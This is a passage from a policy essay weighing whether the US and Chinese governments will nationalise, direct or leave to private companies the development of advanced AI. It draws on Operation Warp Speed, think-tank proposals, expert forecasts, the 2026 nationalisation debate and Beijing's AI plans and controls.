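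Soft nationalisation need not produce such an office. Different departments control exports, military contracts and national laboratories, and each could use its powers separately. The Cairo Review essay argues that this summer's dispute over Fable 5 showed that nobody had settled authority to decide, and that developers, cloud companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised a process among themselves. It predicts that future incidents will create pressure for clearer authority. An effective directing office might have to control cloud companies as well as developers, because cloud companies host the models and can alert officials to problems, as Amazon reportedly did with Fable 5.

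### Operation Warp Speed

Advocates of a public-private AGI programme often cite Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines. The GAO, Congress's audit office, describes it in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) as a partnership between the health and defence departments. The departments announced it in May 2020 with a goal of 300 million doses, the first to be available by January 2021.

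The government chose six companies' vaccine candidates to support, and picked different technologies so that one scientific failure would not end the programme. Moncef Slaoui, a former vaccine executive, led the scientific side, and Gustave Perna, an army general, was chief operating officer. According to *Maintaining Warp Speed*, the leaders responsible for individual products could move them to the next stage and release money quickly. The companies handled most of the manufacturing, and the Food and Drug Administration decided which vaccines the public could have.

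Taxpayers carried much of the risk. The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, and *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts the eventual value of the vaccine orders at $29.2 billion. Pfizer was to get about $2 billion for 100 million doses once it had a working vaccine. But Moderna's first order, worth $1.5 billion, apparently obliged the government to pay even if regulators never approved the product (Morten 2023, *The NIH-Moderna Vaccine*).

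The programme worked quickly. Regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020, each about 95% effective in trials, although the companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January.

But the US government gave the companies ownership or control of intellectual property to persuade them to take part, according to *Global regulatory reforms to promote equitable vaccine access in the next pandemic*. Morten, a critic of the Moderna deal, complains that the negotiators obtained no seats on the company's board and no shared control of its intellectual property or research agenda. He says the government had gone from "senior partner" to "helpless customer" by the time Moderna decided to raise its price from about $25 a dose to $130.

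Warp Speed shows that a government can direct private companies' work through contracts, but that its influence can end when the contracts do. A government that wanted lasting control of AI would have to bargain harder than the US government did.

A government might have less bargaining power over AI developers than the US government had over Moderna. Moderna had never worked on a coronavirus vaccine before 2020, and it relied on government scientists for a key part of the design and for early trials. Frontier AI developers are ahead of government laboratories and are already trying to build AGI with private money, so a promise to buy the product gives officials less power over them. The goal is also harder to define, because there is no agreed test to show that a model is AGI or that it is safe, whereas a clinical trial can show that a vaccine prevents disease.

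Operation Warp Speed's main purpose was to get vaccines to as many people as possible. A government worried about cyberattacks would often want to keep a model from most people, which would conflict with the company's commercial interests. Security also matters more for models than for vaccines, because a thief needs only chips to use stolen model weights but would need a factory to use a stolen vaccine recipe.

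### Proposals for a public-private project

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, applied the Warp Speed model to AGI in its January 2025 *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. It recommended running several "moonshot" programmes in parallel, arguing that AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did and that the country could afford more than one attempt. A computing cluster for AGI would go on a military base, where permits are quicker to obtain and the government would have ready access. The president's AI czar would oversee it and a general would lead it, as in Warp Speed.

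The memorandum also recommended a steering committee of scientists and technologists that would report to the president for six months. Its model was the National Defense Research Committee of 1940. The memorandum credits that committee's members with driving the creation of radar and the atomic bomb. A small strategy team would report to the vice president's office, and a national infrastructure bank would attract private capital with cheap loans and equity investments.

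These were all recommendations, and they left the question of nationalization open. Under the heading "The Nationalization Issue", the Special Competitive Studies Project asked only for clarity about the roles of government and the private sector. A cluster on a military base suggests government control of some compute, but the memorandum did not specify who would own the weights or choose the training runs.

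Later proposals gave companies a larger role or moved further from the military. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it was public, civilian-led and useful to industry. They argue that AGI will be a general-purpose technology rather than a single "wonder weapon". Their programme would pay for energy, data, safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect. They put the annual cost of both the Manhattan Project and Apollo at about 0.4% of GDP, or some $100 billion today.

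In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye wanted the government to set definitions and benchmarks, coordinate compute, guard against spies and fund a few ambitious projects. He was certain that, with enough coordination, this would produce an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold within a year. His prediction is untested because the government did not launch the programme.

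Benson Pham's 2026 student essay in the Hamiltonian Journal calls for a National AGI Consortium. Private companies would hold a majority on its board and match federal funding, and Congress would have to renew it every five years. Pham borrows much of this design from SEMATECH, a semiconductor consortium of the 1980s. The Pentagon paid half of SEMATECH's $200 million annual budget, and 14 companies paid the other half and set the research agenda. The AGI consortium would coordinate energy and compute and fund shared research, but it could not develop its own AGI products. It would not be a national AGI agency in the sense used here, because it would neither build AGI nor direct the companies building it.

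### What forecasters expected

In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy who would build the first AI system able to speed up research on AI algorithms tenfold, assuming that it appeared in the United States by the end of 2035. That is an earlier milestone than AGI as defined here. The exercise did not find that a new Manhattan Project was infeasible, although Laye claimed that it had confirmed this.

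On average, the participants gave a 34% chance that the government would lead the project. To count, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and also acquire the finished model for its own use. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* divides the 34% as follows:

| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
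| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation of a company partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a private company | 3% |

Anderson-Samways and Delaney liken the consortium, the most likely form, to the Manhattan Project. But the figures support one part of the soft nationalisation argument, because contracts and consortia together account for about two-thirds of the total and nationalisation for very little. Participants doubted that the public or industry lobbyists would accept a takeover, and one warned that employees might resign in protest.

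The remaining 66% covers not only cases where companies stay in charge, but also those where a government regulates training heavily or acquires the model only after a company has finished it. Several participants thought acquisition after the fact was the more likely course. The exercise therefore gives no probability for soft nationalisation as a whole. The numbers are also rough, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61% for the main forecast. Discussion hardly changed anyone's mind.

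The response to a crisis exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* fits the gradual view better than an immediate takeover. Participants learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. These conditions were close to ideal for a Manhattan Project, yet participants concentrated on improving the government's understanding of frontier AI and creating a framework for working with companies. The exercise is only a hint about what people might do under pressure, because participants didn't face voters or enemies.

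### Do the measures add up, and do they last?

Sceptics can accept that governments will intervene more and still deny that this will give them control of developers. A testing scheme, a security rule and a defence contract may come from different departments with different aims, and a company can satisfy all three while still choosing its own research. A new administration can also reverse its predecessor's measures. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

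Warp Speed did not last either. The government renamed it and then dissolved it on 31 December 2021, leaving the health department in charge, according to Inside Government Contracts' *New GAO Report HHS Faces Outstanding Issues as It Assumes Vaccine Responsibilities* (2022).

One reply is that several powers together can amount to control even if none does alone. Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe a White House that receives daily reports on a training run and can order it to stop. They separately describe a law requiring companies to give the government a copy of any model with military importance. Neither would meet their definition of a government-led project, but the two together could. Congress could pass such measures years apart without debating whether the government should run AI development.

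Some levers are easier to reverse than others. A president can revoke an executive order in an afternoon, but it would take much longer to declassify a body of research or end the armed forces' reliance on a model they use every day. A company that has reorganised itself around defence contracts may not even want its independence back. Pham's precedents suggest that reversal also depends on whether the threat passes. The War Production Board, which directed industry in the Second World War, closed in November 1945, and SEMATECH gave up federal money after 1996, once the American chip industry had recovered. DARPA, founded in response to Sputnik, still exists because, in Pham's view, the danger of technological surprise never went away. Rivalry with China over AI looks more like DARPA's case than the other two.

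This reply shows how gradual control could last, but not that the government will gain control of research plans. Proponents can say that officials want control only over uses that affect national security and will leave the rest to the market. That may well be right, but it makes their forecast hard to test, since almost any new regulation would seem to confirm it. The forecast is more specific if it means that officials will start to decide which models developers train.

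## The view that private companies stay in charge

On the view that private companies stay in charge, the American and Chinese governments come to see AI as vital to their security but continue to let companies build it and decide which models to train, perhaps under much stricter regulation than today's.

People who hold the best version of this view accept Aschenbrenner's premises that investment will keep growing enormously, that the resulting systems will be able to do every cognitive job, and that no country will be able to compete militarily without them. They reject only his conclusion that a government project must follow.

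### Electricity and the bomb

The same premises would also have implied a Manhattan Project for electricity, since tanks, missiles and the factories that make them all depend on it. Yet electricity began as a private, decentralised business, and in the United States private companies still generate most of it. Proponents make a similar point about steel, explosives, jet engines and computing, which governments bought for their armed forces, often without being the largest customer. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, and proponents expect AI to be another.

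Governments could leave these industries in private hands and guard only the last few steps of production, because the secrets lay there. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a country that has both still can't build the bomber without the blueprints and the right engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that the government directly oversees so much of the supply chain.

In this analogy, an AI model is the electricity. The armed forces would buy access to it, add their own secret data and tools, and guard those additions. Situational Awareness itself partly supports the argument, since it describes newly trained models as "hobbled" until developers add tools and context. On one software engineering test, GPT-4 solved about 2% of problems by itself, while Devin, a product that surrounds a model with extra software, solved between 14% and 23%. Those figures are from 2024, and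 the argument weakens as models need less help.

The history is also more complicated than the analogy. The dam and factories that Henry Ford tried to acquire at Muscle Shoals existed because the government had needed explosives. German submarines were threatening imports of Chilean saltpeter, an essential ingredient, and Kim explains that the substitute process available to the Americans used enormous amounts of electricity. So President Wilson had a hydroelectric dam built. In computing, governments were funders as well as customers. Higdon points out in *The CEO and the Spy* that Cold War military spending paid for core technologies behind the internet and satellite navigation. These cases support a narrower claim, that a government can pay for a technology's early development, or produce some of it in wartime, without taking charge of the whole industry.

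AI is most like electricity in having many different buyers. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, more than half of the Fortune 500 each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over a 12-month period, and no single customer supplied more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If the prospectus counts federal departments together, the US government as a whole also supplied no more than 10%. Unlike a maker of fighter aircraft, a company with so many other customers can risk disappointing the Pentagon.

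But the hard part of building frontier AI is the training run, which takes vast numbers of advanced chips, just as the hard part of building a nuclear bomb is enriching uranium. A few engineers at a start-up can add tools to a finished model in months, at comparatively little cost. Guarding only these last steps would therefore leave the weights, the expensive part, with the company.

Some abilities also need little further work before a military can use them. A model with the hacking skills that Anthropic claims for Claude Mythos Preview is close to being a weapon when it finishes training. The electricity analogy is therefore already poor for cyberattack. It works better for logistics, intelligence analysis or weapons design, where a model is of limited use without the military's own data and equipment.

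The analogy with electricity is an argument about what will happen, because it draws on how governments behaved when they had similar motives. The economist Tyler Cowen's argument about capacity is also about what will happen. According to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), a summary of his column, he argues that the strongest models exist because the private sector built them, even in China, where the state plays a far bigger part in the economy. If neither government knows how to do the work better than companies do, each has a selfish reason to leave it to them.

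### Secrecy, speed and public trust

Chessen and Martell oppose a secret, military AGI programme mainly because a general-purpose technology, unlike a bomb, is worth little until millions of people learn to use it. They follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that national technological power depends mostly on how well a country spreads a technology through its economy. Knowledge of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has been spreading around the world since 2017, so they also think an attempt to keep AGI research secret would probably fail and hold back American progress.

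There is some evidence that secrecy hinders innovation. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the US patent office ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The office lifted the orders in bulk when the war ended, but affected companies had moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders also made it harder to sell the inventions and to build on them.

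Yet the orders apparently did keep sensitive technology out of public view. A government that cares more about denying a technology to an enemy than about improving it might accept that trade-off, as the American government evidently did during the war. The drawbacks of secrecy are therefore a poor guide to whether officials will choose it.

Chessen and Martell base their argument about trust on the history of nuclear power. By their count it has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but the public associated it with nuclear weapons and feared invisible radiation, so reactors spread much more slowly. They expect secret, militarised AGI development to cause similar suspicion, leading to heavier regulation and fewer users. The comparison is suggestive at best, because reactors were also expensive to build. Private development hasn't won much trust for AI either. HeadTopics'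 *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny* describes growing public protests around the world, many of them over data centres.

Chessen and Martell add that a centralised race would favour China, which is good at huge construction projects. It planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and has been adding five times as much power generation each year as the United States. This is advice, and they don't advise leaving everything to companies, since they also want their Apollo-style programme. Their argument supports a forecast of company-run AI only if officials come to accept it and Congress doesn't fund the programme.

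### The nationalisation debate of 2026

Nationalisation was actively debated in politics from 2026. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But he also said that nationalisation didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism. Altman has an obvious interest in the answer, though few others in the debate have offered a forecast.

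By early June Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing that the public own half of the big AI companies. Under his plan, HeadTopics reports, the shares would go into a $7 trillion fund that paid everyone in the country $1,000 a year, and the government would use its votes to block harmful decisions. Half of the votes might let the government overrule managers about what to train. Altman was suggesting a much smaller stake of 5% in each leading company, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

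Adam Thierer rejected both kinds of plan in his June essay for the R Street Institute. He argues that progress comes from many companies trying different things, most of which fail, whereas a government that part-owns the industry must decide which companies and methods deserve support. Companies would then put their effort into pleasing officials. His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to help reform it, concluded that the industry had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers.

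Thierer's other great worry is speech. People will increasingly learn about the world through AI, and a government with a stake in the models could influence the models' answers. He cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over jokes about the president. But this example also weakens his case, because the broadcasters are privately owned. That didn't protect them from a regulator who could take away their licences, and it might not protect AI developers either.

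The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to seize the AI companies. His October column argued that a few oligarchs control a weapon of mass destruction and that outsiders can't tell whether they are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. He was harshest about a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair, because setting a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal.

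Some readers took the column as a call to bail out the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take control, which he calls a question of sovereignty. But Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that the Constitution requires "just compensation" for property the government takes.

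Thierer and Ackerman both fear concentrated power. Thierer trusts competing companies to limit one another and expects a government owner to abuse its position. Ackerman thinks the companies are already a small oligarchy working its way into the security state, and that only public ownership can control them. Thierer's reliance on competition is difficult to sustain because very few companies can afford to train frontier models. Ackerman's proposal has the problem that seizure would give the models directly to the security state he distrusts.

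The debate does not divide neatly into left and right. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) would go further than Sanders, while Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects that AI is a weapon for cheapening labour and would remain one under public ownership. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, make their recommendation conditional on the companies failing to win over investors. (This Sanders is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

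Among opponents of government involvement in AI, the Cato Institute (2026) compares AI today with the internet in 1996 and asks what would have happened if the government had invested in MySpace or Yahoo as its champion. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* points out that the designers of a government model would have to decide which newspapers it trusted, and that their choice might change with the party in power.

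Nearly all of these arguments are about what should happen. The argument from liberty could still affect events if it persuaded judges, voters or officials. Thierer can quote an influential ally, Trump's adviser David Sacks, who warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. But the administration has continued to buy shares in companies. By the end of November it had stakes in 41, according to a Cato analysis in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and Trump had reportedly raised the idea of adding Nvidia. He also repeated to TIME that the government might buy stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

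Whether such purchases threaten company control depends on their terms. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of Intel and received no board seat. It holds a golden share in U.S. Steel, and Thierer says it used its special position there to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A similar right over an AI developer could extend to research plans. The government can also influence a company without owning shares. CBS News describes the White House as instrumental in restoring Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive after this autumn's scandals, when the government owned no stake in the company.

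### Customer, tester and regulator

A government that left development to companies could still have large and powerful AI offices, though their officials would not choose which model to build next. The armed forces would need an office to buy models and adapt them for secret uses. Testers would look for dangerous abilities, and regulators might be able to block a release or shut a system down. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which has a sponsor from each party, would require companies to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* also calls for licences, independent safety tests and legal liability, and rejects September's voluntary White House accord as a substitute.

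Rivalry with China gives each office more to do. The Pentagon wants new models before the Chinese military has equivalents, testers need to know what a stolen model could do, and export officials have more chips to track. But rivalry also makes a takeover riskier, because the country could lose its lead if the government managed it badly. Thierer makes this argument, and Trump said something similar in September, when he declared that "whoever wins AI wins" and cited competition with China as a reason not to slow companies down. A leader who thinks this way may tighten security around the developers and buy a great deal from them, but still see no benefit in running them.

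Regulators also have their own reason to avoid ownership. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, told CBS News that a government with shares in some companies is like a referee with a stake in the teams. If the government owned one developer, other developers would have good reason to distrust every test result and every decision to block a release.

The view that companies will stay in charge would be even stronger if the race were mainly commercial. The Bennett School (2026) considers it misleading to treat the companies' fight for market share as a contest between their governments. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two races, one among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, both limited only by money and physical constraints. His description fits the evidence better, given American chip controls and the president's statements. It also suggests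 that intense rivalry between states can coexist with company-run development, at least for some years.

### AI that does AI research

The comparison with electricity is weakest if AI systems learn to do AI research. A country that fell three months behind in electrification lost very little, but an AI model that could improve its successors, as no power station can, might turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose two developers are three months apart and the leader's new model makes its research ten times faster. By the time the rival has an equally good model three months later, the leader has done another 30 months' worth of work at the old pace.

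Such a system would also undermine the argument about the bomber. A rival with electricity still lacks the engineers to build a B-2, but AGI by definition can do the engineers' intellectual work. A rival that stole the weights could therefore use the system to do much of the engineering, though the theft would not provide the blueprints, materials or factories.

This is a near-term worry for the companies. Anthropic told investors that its models already contribute to its research and that progress could outrun its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", so that AI builds better AI inside a private company. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI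 can't yet do this without people, but Anthropic warned earlier this year that this ability could come sooner than people are ready for.

Proponents can reply that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If the leader has to wait for computing power, a model that thinks ten times faster won't speed up research tenfold. The gap will then grow more slowly than in the illustration, though nobody knows how much more slowly.

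People who hold this view can also accept that the analogy fails and still doubt that a government would build its own developer, because it may not have time. If AI transforms ordinary jobs several years before it can do research, officials will have a long warning and could take control of the chips. But if both abilities arrive in the same model, a company will have the decisive system before the government has decided what to do, and moving the work to a new agency would interrupt it when delay would do the most harm.

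A government in that position would probably leave the researchers at the company and offer to cooperate with it, under an implicit threat of legislation. It would not need its own developer, but it would be unlikely to let the company alone decide what to train next. The same reply that counts against a state-run programme therefore makes state direction of the company more likely.

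## The view that the United States and China will organise differently

The fourth view is that rivalry gives both governments a reason to act, but domestic politics determines what they build. If Washington ends up directing its developers, Beijing need not do the same, even if it is equally alarmed. Officials under pressure usually turn to existing institutions, because a new agency would have to take its staff, money and legal powers from somebody else. When Washington wanted to keep foreigners away from Anthropic's models in June, it used an existing export law. A Chinese official with the same worry could go through the Communist Party, a ministry, a state investment fund or a provincial government.

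An essay in China-US Focus argues that governments should leave technical choices to the market and create conditions in which AGI research is affordable, "politically acceptable" and safe for society. This recommendation helps explain why the two countries might diverge, because courts, voters and shareholders limit what is acceptable in Washington, while Party leaders have far more say in Beijing.

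People who expect divergence disagree about its direction. Some think the party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it controls, will centralise AGI development earlier and more fully than Washington. The state would then direct or run AGI development in China, while companies stayed in charge of it in the United States. Others think Beijing mostly wants to spread AI through the economy, make its own chips and support several lines of research, none of which requires a single AGI programme. If they are right, Chinese companies will keep choosing which models to build, and the United States could become the more centralised of the two.

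### What Beijing's plans say about AGI

Chinese AI policy starts with the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, who hold occasional study sessions on AI. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issue plans, sometimes jointly. The National Development and Reform Commission fits these into wider economic policy, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) deals with manufacturers and AI companies, and the Ministry of Science and Technology supports research. Provinces and cities also write their own plans.

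Johnson (2025) makes the fullest case that this system is centralising around AGI, in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. He traces the goal to a 2017 State Council plan that included general AI theory among its research targets. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore the frontiers of AI. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". By then, cities and provinces, beginning with Beijing, had put AGI into their own plans. Johnson concludes that China has joined research and deployment in "a single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power". He forecasts more prescriptive targets for compute and model capability, followed by new national programmes.

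Much of this depends on translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, a system with many uses. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, considers the second meaning a safe reading of the term as Beijing used it in 2017. In that case, Johnson's account would lose its starting point. Johnson also relies on a June 2025 meeting at which MIIT officials discussed "general large models", but a large model with many uses isn't necessarily AGI. By Johnson's own account, Xi's remarks in April 2025 called for companies to lead the innovation system, which is hard to reconcile with a single state project.

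The wording has since become clearer. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government undertook to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and mentioned general-purpose large models separately, so Qian thinks it did mean AGI this time. But AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary, and "explore" is a modest verb for a government that means to win a race. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". (An AGI-pilled person is convinced that AGI is near and will matter more than almost anything else.)

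Beijing's numerical targets are for how widely AI is used. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as AI Plus, covers six fields, including science, industry and public administration. It sets targets for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These devices include phones, cars, robots and household appliances, so companies could meet the targets without building AGI.

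On research, the State Council promised to support "multi-path technology exploration" and new model architectures, which is nearly the opposite of committing to one route. It also encouraged universities to give students course credit for open-source work, which suggests that officials did not expect to classify the best of it. The South China Morning Post read AI Plus as stopping short of pursuing AGI, which is closer to the text than Johnson's view that it effectively made "applied AGI" a national benchmark.

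Three further sets of guidelines came out in October 2026. The Central Committee and the State Council issued the first on 9 October, turning Xi's statements on high-tech growth into 19 tasks. These guidelines, translated in National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026), call for national laboratories to organise major science projects, but also encourage capable private companies to lead national projects. Officials can upgrade a company's own research to a national project if it meets strategic needs. This could let the state direct private research indirectly, since a company that leads a national project presumably accepts the state's goals for it.

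Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) reports that the same guidelines warn against blind investment and "swarm-like" rushes into new industries, and hold officials accountable for major losses. The warning fits either version of the view, because a government would try to stop provinces from wasting resources whether it wanted to concentrate them on AGI or only to avoid more bubbles.

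The other two documents fit the second version better. On 21 October the leadership called for a range of technical approaches to AI and other frontier technologies, according to National Law Review's *China Issues “Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological Innovation* (2026). Two days later the State Council's General Office set out 18 tasks for creating jobs and limiting job losses from AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Policy documents called "opinions" convey policy direction but don't have the force of law, so they are better evidence of what leaders want than of what companies do.

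### State institutes that want to build AGI

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the closest thing in either country to a national AGI agency. It was founded in 2020 and has the backing of Beijing's city government and the ministries of science and education. *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as the only Chinese laboratory that openly makes AGI its sole mission. BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, told state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

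Zhu was making a case for his own institute, and his comparison doesn't show that the leadership agreed. BIGAI has no known authority over private developers. CSET found that it has chosen not to build very large language models and instead studies how a system might learn from little data, as people do. BIGAI is a national AGI agency only in the sense that the state supports it and AGI is its goal, whereas the agency in most forecasts would command the country's best developers or replace them.

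The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-affiliated laboratory, expects AGI to come mainly through "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change rather than the next word. Local governments have founded other laboratories, including the Shanghai AI Lab. According to High Capacity, a newsletter by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, these laboratories play a key role in basic research, industry standards and training people. This makes them more suppliers to the private developers than substitutes for them.

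Many Chinese researchers also have a different kind of AI in mind from the one American laboratories are trying to build. The leading American developers hope to automate programming and then AI research itself. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes another sequence: "First, you build a brain", then give it hands and feet so that it can act in the world and learn from the results. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University expects AI to progress from conversation to action in virtual worlds and then in the physical world. But there is no consensus in China. Qian reports that DeepSeek has no clear interest in robots and that Z.ai still treats programming agents as central.

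Qian attributes the interest in robots partly to circumstances, since a theory in which AGI requires physical experience suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. The theory would also suit a more dispersed programme than Aschenbrenner's American project, which gathers a few hundred researchers at one secure site. Robots have to learn in many workplaces, and Chinese local governments already fund training centres where hundreds of robots practise. Georgetown analysts cited by The Washington Times (2025) say a pilot scheme in Wuhan aims to build AI into the city's industry, commerce and daily life. Even if China is determined to build AGI, it might spread the work over dozens of cities.

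The Georgetown analysts therefore hold a position between the two versions. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes general AI as a "state-sponsored goal" that China pursues through a diversified portfolio of research. Outsiders do not seem to know how large that portfolio is. William Hannas, the centre's lead analyst, collected Chinese funding plans for 2024 and 2025, but the total going to alternative routes to AGI remained difficult to determine.

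Chinese experts disagree about whether AGI should be the goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate aim. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI development strategy, thinks that delivering AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand narrative of AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, also wants the country to concentrate on practical problems. All three are talking about what China should pursue, and Wu and Ren run companies that profit from the course they recommend.

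### Companies and provinces in competition

Yu calls the Chinese arrangement managed pluralism and sums it up with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state provides much of the electricity, land, data-centre planning and technical education, and companies then compete to make the models.

*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. Chinese AI companies compete fiercely on price and for staff. In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices within days. Two years later, DeepSeek made a 75% cut to the price of its V4-Pro model permanent. Companies also poach one another's researchers with offers worth millions. Chinese commentators call this "involution", a struggle in which everyone works harder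 and hardly anyone gains.

Provincial governments make this worse, because more than thirty of them back AI companies, Lin writes, each hoping to claim credit for the next DeepSeek and some supporting companies based elsewhere. Anhui's development plan gives competition with other regions, not national security, as the reason for its investments. A central planner trying to build AGI quickly would probably want to merge some of these efforts, but the number of AI companies has kept growing. It had passed 6,600 by December, up from about 5,100 in mid-2025, according to an MIIT briefing in 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* (2026). Most of these firms don't train frontier models, so the figure is better evidence about the industry as a whole than about the few companies that matter for AGI.

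Rivalry between provinces could also obscure the central government's intentions. In Johnson's account, local governments serve as testbeds for goals set by central leaders, and the provinces' AGI competitions and subsidies are part of the national design. Some of this is surely right, since local officials everywhere in China borrow the language of central plans. But Qian finds that state-backed laboratories interpret AI Plus creatively to justify AGI research, and that scientists' ideas about AGI later appear in national plans. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must act in and adapt to the physical world, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session. On this account, interest in AGI spread from the laboratories to the leadership, and any central programme would begin with the scientists.

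### What the state can make companies do

Beijing has several ways to control developers, and the evidence for them varies.

Licensing is the best documented of China's controls on AI. In AI Plus, the State Council promised to improve the existing security assessment and registration systems, which let officials block a model's public release. There is no comparable public evidence that officials use these systems to choose which model a company trains next.

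The published policy on chips concerns where computing happens. Since 2022, the East Data, West Computing project has steered data centres to western regions with cheap land and power, such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Yu also describes procurement mandates that guarantee demand for Chinese chips, and informal guidance to state-linked data centres to move away from Nvidia. Informal guidance is rarely documented, so knowledge of it depends mostly on press reports and company behaviour. Favouring Chinese chips is also different from deciding how many chips each developer gets, a power that a central AGI programme would need.

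Chinese state money reaches the industry through investment funds. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) mentions a new national venture capital fund of $138 billion whose main targets include AI for robots. The biggest developers have other sources of money. OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* (2026), a Korean commentary, reports that ByteDance arranged a syndicated loan of $29.6 billion and that Alibaba decided to issue HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI infrastructure. According to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026), DeepSeek was reportedly raising at least $12 billion in October with Tencent's backing. If the reports are right, Tencent is paying for a large part of the growth of another private developer, and the state is not the main funder of either.

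Beijing can still veto a company's owner. After Meta bought Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, for $2 billion, the Chinese government ordered Meta to unwind the deal and moved to limit US investment in sensitive technology firms. The order did not cover what Manus would build, and the company has since raised $500 million from other investors.

Some of China's travel limits are set out in law, while others are reported by unnamed sources. Rules in force since 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's industrial or technological security, as AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported. They also cover people who break technology export rules, and Pandey (2026), in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans*, notes that analysts worry about how broad they are. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass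 family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cites unnamed sources who say that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced travel restrictions since earlier this year, and that some executives' spouses and children now need permission too. MIIT did not respond to a request for comment.

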